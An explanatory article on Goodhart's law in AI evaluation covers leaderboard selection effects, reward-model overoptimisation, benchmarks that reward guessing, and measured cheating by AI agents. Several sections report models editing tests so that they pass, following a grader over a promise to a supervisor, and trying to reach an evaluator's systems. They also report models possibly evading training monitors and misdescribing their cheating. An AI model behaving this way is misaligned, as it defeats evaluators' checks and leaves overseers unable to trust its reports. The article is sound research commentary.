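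The psychologist Donald Campbell went further in the same decade, arguing that the more people rely on a number for social decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it should monitor. One of his examples was school tests, whose scores are a good guide to what pupils know while teachers aim at general competence. When teachers aim at the scores instead, the scores become a less reliable guide and the teaching gets worse. Goodhart's claim implies that an AI laboratory loses a useful gauge when it optimises a measure, and Campbell's implies that the laboratory may also build a worse model than it would have built without the measure.

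### Four ways a proxy fails

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms of Goodhart's law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) illustrates two of them with examples about the length of a chatbot's answers.

- Regressional: the proxy contains some error, so whatever scores highest has probably been lucky. A laboratory that keeps the best of several chatbots on one benchmark will usually find that its lead shrinks on the next.
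- Extremal: the proxy and the goal go together in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. If the longer of two short answers is usually better, a program that learns to prefer length will reward a chatbot for writing pages when a sentence would do.
- Causal: something else produces both the proxy and the goal, so raising the proxy leaves the goal where it was. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative.
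- Adversarial: someone, or a machine, raises the proxy by means that its designers did not intend. Some models trained to write code that passes automatic tests have learned to edit the tests.

*Embedded Agency* describes the regressional form as the easiest to deal with, because a statistician can estimate how much of a high score is luck and subtract it. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because it appears only after optimisation has moved well beyond typical answers.

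### How much of a high score is luck

Suppose a benchmark score is the sum of a system's true ability and a random error, and both follow a bell curve. The best estimate of the system's ability is then:

expected ability = average + (score − average) × V(ability) ÷ (V(ability) + V(error))

V stands for variance, which measures how widely a quantity varies. If ability and error have equal variance, the fraction is a half, so a system that scores 3 units above average is expected to be 1.5 units above average in ability, with luck accounting for the other 1.5 units.

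Averaging four independent runs cuts the variance of the error to a quarter, so a system that still scores 3 above average is expected to have a true ability 2.4 above average. But averaging does not reduce a constant error, such as a benchmark's bias toward one company's style of answer.

When a measure's errors follow a bell curve, the highest scorer is still the best choice, though it is not as good as it looks. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that whether this holds depends on how often very large errors occur. Imagine a marking program with a bug that gives one system in a thousand an enormous score. The bug will seldom decide which of ten systems comes first, but among a million systems the winner will almost certainly be one that came first because of the bug, and it will probably be of average ability. El-Mhamdi and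 Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation becomes useless in this way, and strong when it does harm.

A company can also get a higher score through luck by testing many variants of a model and publishing only the best result. If ten variants are equally good, the highest of their scores will on average be too high by about 1.5 standard deviations of the measurement error. With two variants the figure is about 0.6, and with 27 it is about 2.0.

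### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the time. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies privately tested many variants there and published only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and ten from Google, but none from academic laboratories. Some of these researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

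Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model to see how much private testing helps. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Arena, the leaderboard's operator, replied that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error, about 20 points either way. That is true, but a company that publishes the higher of two scores benefits from that error.

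The size of the benefit is also disputed. Singh and colleagues' paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objects that they chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and estimates the actual gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If the variants are equally good, 3,000 votes between evenly matched models give a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 scores would be about 14 points too high, which is close to Arena's figure. To gain 100 points, a company would need variants that differ in how much voters like them, and part of the gain would then reflect voters' real preference for the chosen variant.

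Arena adds that the error fades as new visitors vote on the released model. It promised that if more than ten variants were tested at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. New votes remove the effect of luck, but they can't correct for tastes that visitors share. If visitors like flattery, a company that tests 27 variants may release the most flattering one, and new visitors will favour it too.

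The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response ignored the withheld scores. He argued that hiding them encourages companies to game the leaderboard and deprives everyone else of evidence about how well those companies are doing. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score and limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. Arena defends private testing, saying it is open to all companies and helps them find their best models.

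### Training past the peak

Training puts much more pressure on a measure than choosing between finished models does, because it adjusts a model thousands of times in whatever direction raises the score. Laboratories often train chatbots on scores from a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Gao and colleagues investigated how far this training can go before the answers get worse.

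Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so a large reward model took their place. Its score, the "gold" score, counted as the true quality of an answer. The experiment had three steps:

1. The gold model, with 6 billion parameters, picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
2. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these choices. These were the proxies.
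3. They optimised a language model's answers against one proxy at a time, and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. Under both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed this curve:

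gold score = d × (α − β × d)

- d is the distance between the optimised answers and the original model's. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.
- α (alpha) sets how fast quality improves at first.
- β (beta) sets how quickly the proxy's faults take over.

For reinforcement learning, the logarithm of d replaces the d inside the brackets. The table uses invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β.

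| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The peak comes at a distance of α/(2β), which here is 2.5 and corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from just ten answers gives nearly three-quarters of the possible gain. Choosing from a million gives a worse result than choosing from a hundred.

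Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training comparisons improved the gold score and reduced its later decline. Luck alone can't explain the decline, because with bell-shaped errors the gold score would lag behind the proxy score but keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation leads to answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked no better than stopping early.

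The experiment doesn't account for people sometimes choosing an answer that only looks like what they want. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse, so training had exploited other faults besides length.

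In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much further a proxy can be optimised when it is trained on more comparisons. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only about 40%. They recommend that the model's distance from its starting point be allowed to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

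A developer training a real chatbot has no gold score to check, and the proxy score keeps rising after quality has peaked. The developer can detect the decline only by continuing to collect judgements that are not used in training.

### Marks for guessing

A test's marking scheme can encourage bad habits even if every question is good. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

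"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep guessing when unsure because most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at someone's birthday has about one chance in 365 of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper used right-or-wrong marking. The tenth gave partial credit, but its marking guide might still rate an admission of ignorance below a passable answer that contains invented facts.

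Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first declines to answer the other 40, while the second guesses and gets four of them right. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, the second model scores 64 and the first scores 60, even though the second gave 36 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues would deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model the penalty beforehand. With a penalty of 3 points, a model whose chance of being right is p can expect this score for answering:

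p − 3 × (1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only when p is more than 75%. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% sure loses 0.6. The guesser in the example would now score 64 − 108, or −44, against 60 for the more careful model. In general, a penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for 75% confidence, but its own formula gives 3.)

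The way benchmarks are marked only partly explains why models make factual errors. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a model will make some after its first stage of training, even if the training text contains none. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to invent at least a fifth of birthdays. They offer no experiment showing that models guess less when laboratories change their marking. But the incentive to guess is clear, and adding a separate test for false statements would do little to change it while the best-known benchmarks still reward guessing.

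Evaluators can also measure guessing directly. Artificial Analysis takes the questions that a model did not answer correctly on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, and reports how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The guesser in the example has a rate of 100%, and the more careful model has a rate of 0%.

A model that guesses less often can still make more false statements. A model that knows 90% of the answers and guesses at half of the rest is wrong on 5% of all questions. One that knows 40% and guesses at a tenth of the rest is wrong on 6%. A buyer needs to see both the guessing rate and the share of correct answers.

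### Learning to serve the grader

A model trained on many graded tasks may learn to work out what the grader checks and supply it, which is a more general habit than guessing. This habit is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, the model behaves just like one that does what they want.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader. The researchers wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and articles, and trained two copies of the same model on them. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preferences in the instructions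 because a capable model may recognise such instructions as a test and give whatever answer it thinks the testers want.

In the main test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its work. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. What the company's leadership wanted made little difference.

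Højmark and colleagues found similar results with harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. In 14 coding tests, the grader's preference conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law, and the models followed the grader more as training went on. When two of the other authorities conflicted, the models' choices changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to the documents.

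The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the method needed much adjustment to work reliably. Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained on programming tasks until it learned to edit the tests. On one coding-style choice, the grader's preference shifted that model's behaviour by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Learning to cheat on particular tests had apparently made the model more likely to follow graders' preferences in general.

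An experiment at Anthropic suggests that this habit can be confined to graded work. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the most badly designed tasks they could find. The model cheated freely on graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot. It agreed to help when the researchers told it that its response would be graded and made a grader visible. An ordinary safety test that doesn't look like a graded task might therefore miss the problem.

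*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why training produces such habits. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the spread of a trait to how closely the trait is associated with success. In a simple simulation, a trait that earned no reward itself became more common when it tended to accompany good actions, and rarer when it tended to accompany bad ones.

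*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes a model more likely to start seeking reward. Suppose a laboratory divides a fixed number of training attempts evenly among 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind helps in 1% of the attempts, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them. This is a problem for developers because varied training is also the usual way to stop a model from relying on narrow tricks.

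### How often models cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published how often AI agents cheated in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports the lowest rate, 0.8%, for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

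Gray Swan recommends aiming for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. A model that cheats on 0.8% of opportunities, independently each time, has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

These rates depend heavily on the test. CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, offers models shortcuts such as a hidden answer key or a competitor's work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated on it 11% of the time, the lowest rate of any model tested but nearly three times its own rate on Gray Swan's test. The next lowest, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39% of the time. Either test can show a buyer that some models cheat far more than others, but neither predicts how often a model will cheat in the buyer's own office.

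The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models cheated in its tests of hacking skill, where a model must find a hidden code without breaking the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, cheating did not consistently rise or fall with models' ability, which suggests that training methods matter more. One test was impossible to solve because of a mistake in its set-up. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, and set off a security alert.

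### Remedies and their limits

Keeping questions secret stops people from memorising the answers, but it wouldn't have helped on Chatbot Arena. Visitors there made up new requests all the time, and companies could still gain by publishing the best of many scores. Companies can correct for this selection by testing the chosen variant again on new questions, publishing only the second result, and stating how many variants they tried. A model that can search the computer it is running on may also look for the secret answers. Some models in AISI's tests probed the marking software for the solution.

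Using several measures makes it harder to raise a score by exploiting the faults in any one. Aouad and colleagues cite work in which combining several reward models reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it, presumably because models that learn from the same human choices share some of their mistakes. Reporting the results separately also gives more information than a total. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, but Gemini 4 Argon best resisted malicious instructions hidden in the material it read. A company that mostly needs an agent to read strangers' emails could not see this difference in an overall safety score.

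Penalties can only discourage behaviour that the evaluator detects. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, told IT Brew that models may learn to evade the monitors used during training if that is the easiest way to earn the reward. A heavy penalty for wrong answers has a different drawback, because a model can avoid it by answering almost nothing.

Evaluators can also examine how a model got its result. AISI staff read the records of test runs by hand before publishing a score, and an automated monitor helps them find suspicious actions. Asking the model is not enough, because when AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. Reading the records takes time that evaluators may not have before a release, and a reader can miss a method of cheating that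 nobody anticipated. AISI expects cheating to become harder to detect as models improve.

None of this makes a measure safe to optimise without limit. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Joar Skalse and colleagues that, except in trivial cases, a proxy is immune to this kind of failure only if it ranks all possible behaviours in the same order as the true goal. No practical test of intelligence comes close to meeting that condition, so a laboratory that waited for a test that did would have to work without a measure.

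Its researchers would still have to choose between models, and would probably rely on impressive demonstrations, sales or the opinion of whoever is in charge. Those are proxies too, and outsiders would find them harder to check than a published score. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, optimising a flawed proxy improved the answers considerably before it began to make them worse. Chess programmers improved their programs for decades by counting wins, although they learned less about thinking than they had hoped.

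Campbell's warning applies when optimisation continues for too long. With the invented values in the table, the gold score falls back to zero at a distance of 5, and beyond that the model is worse than it was before optimisation. Best-of-n would need about 200 billion answers to get that far, but reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point. To check whether it has passed the peak, a laboratory can ask people who had no part in the training to compare the model's new answers with its old ones. If they prefer the old answers while the proxy score is still rising, the laboratory should go back to the earlier version.
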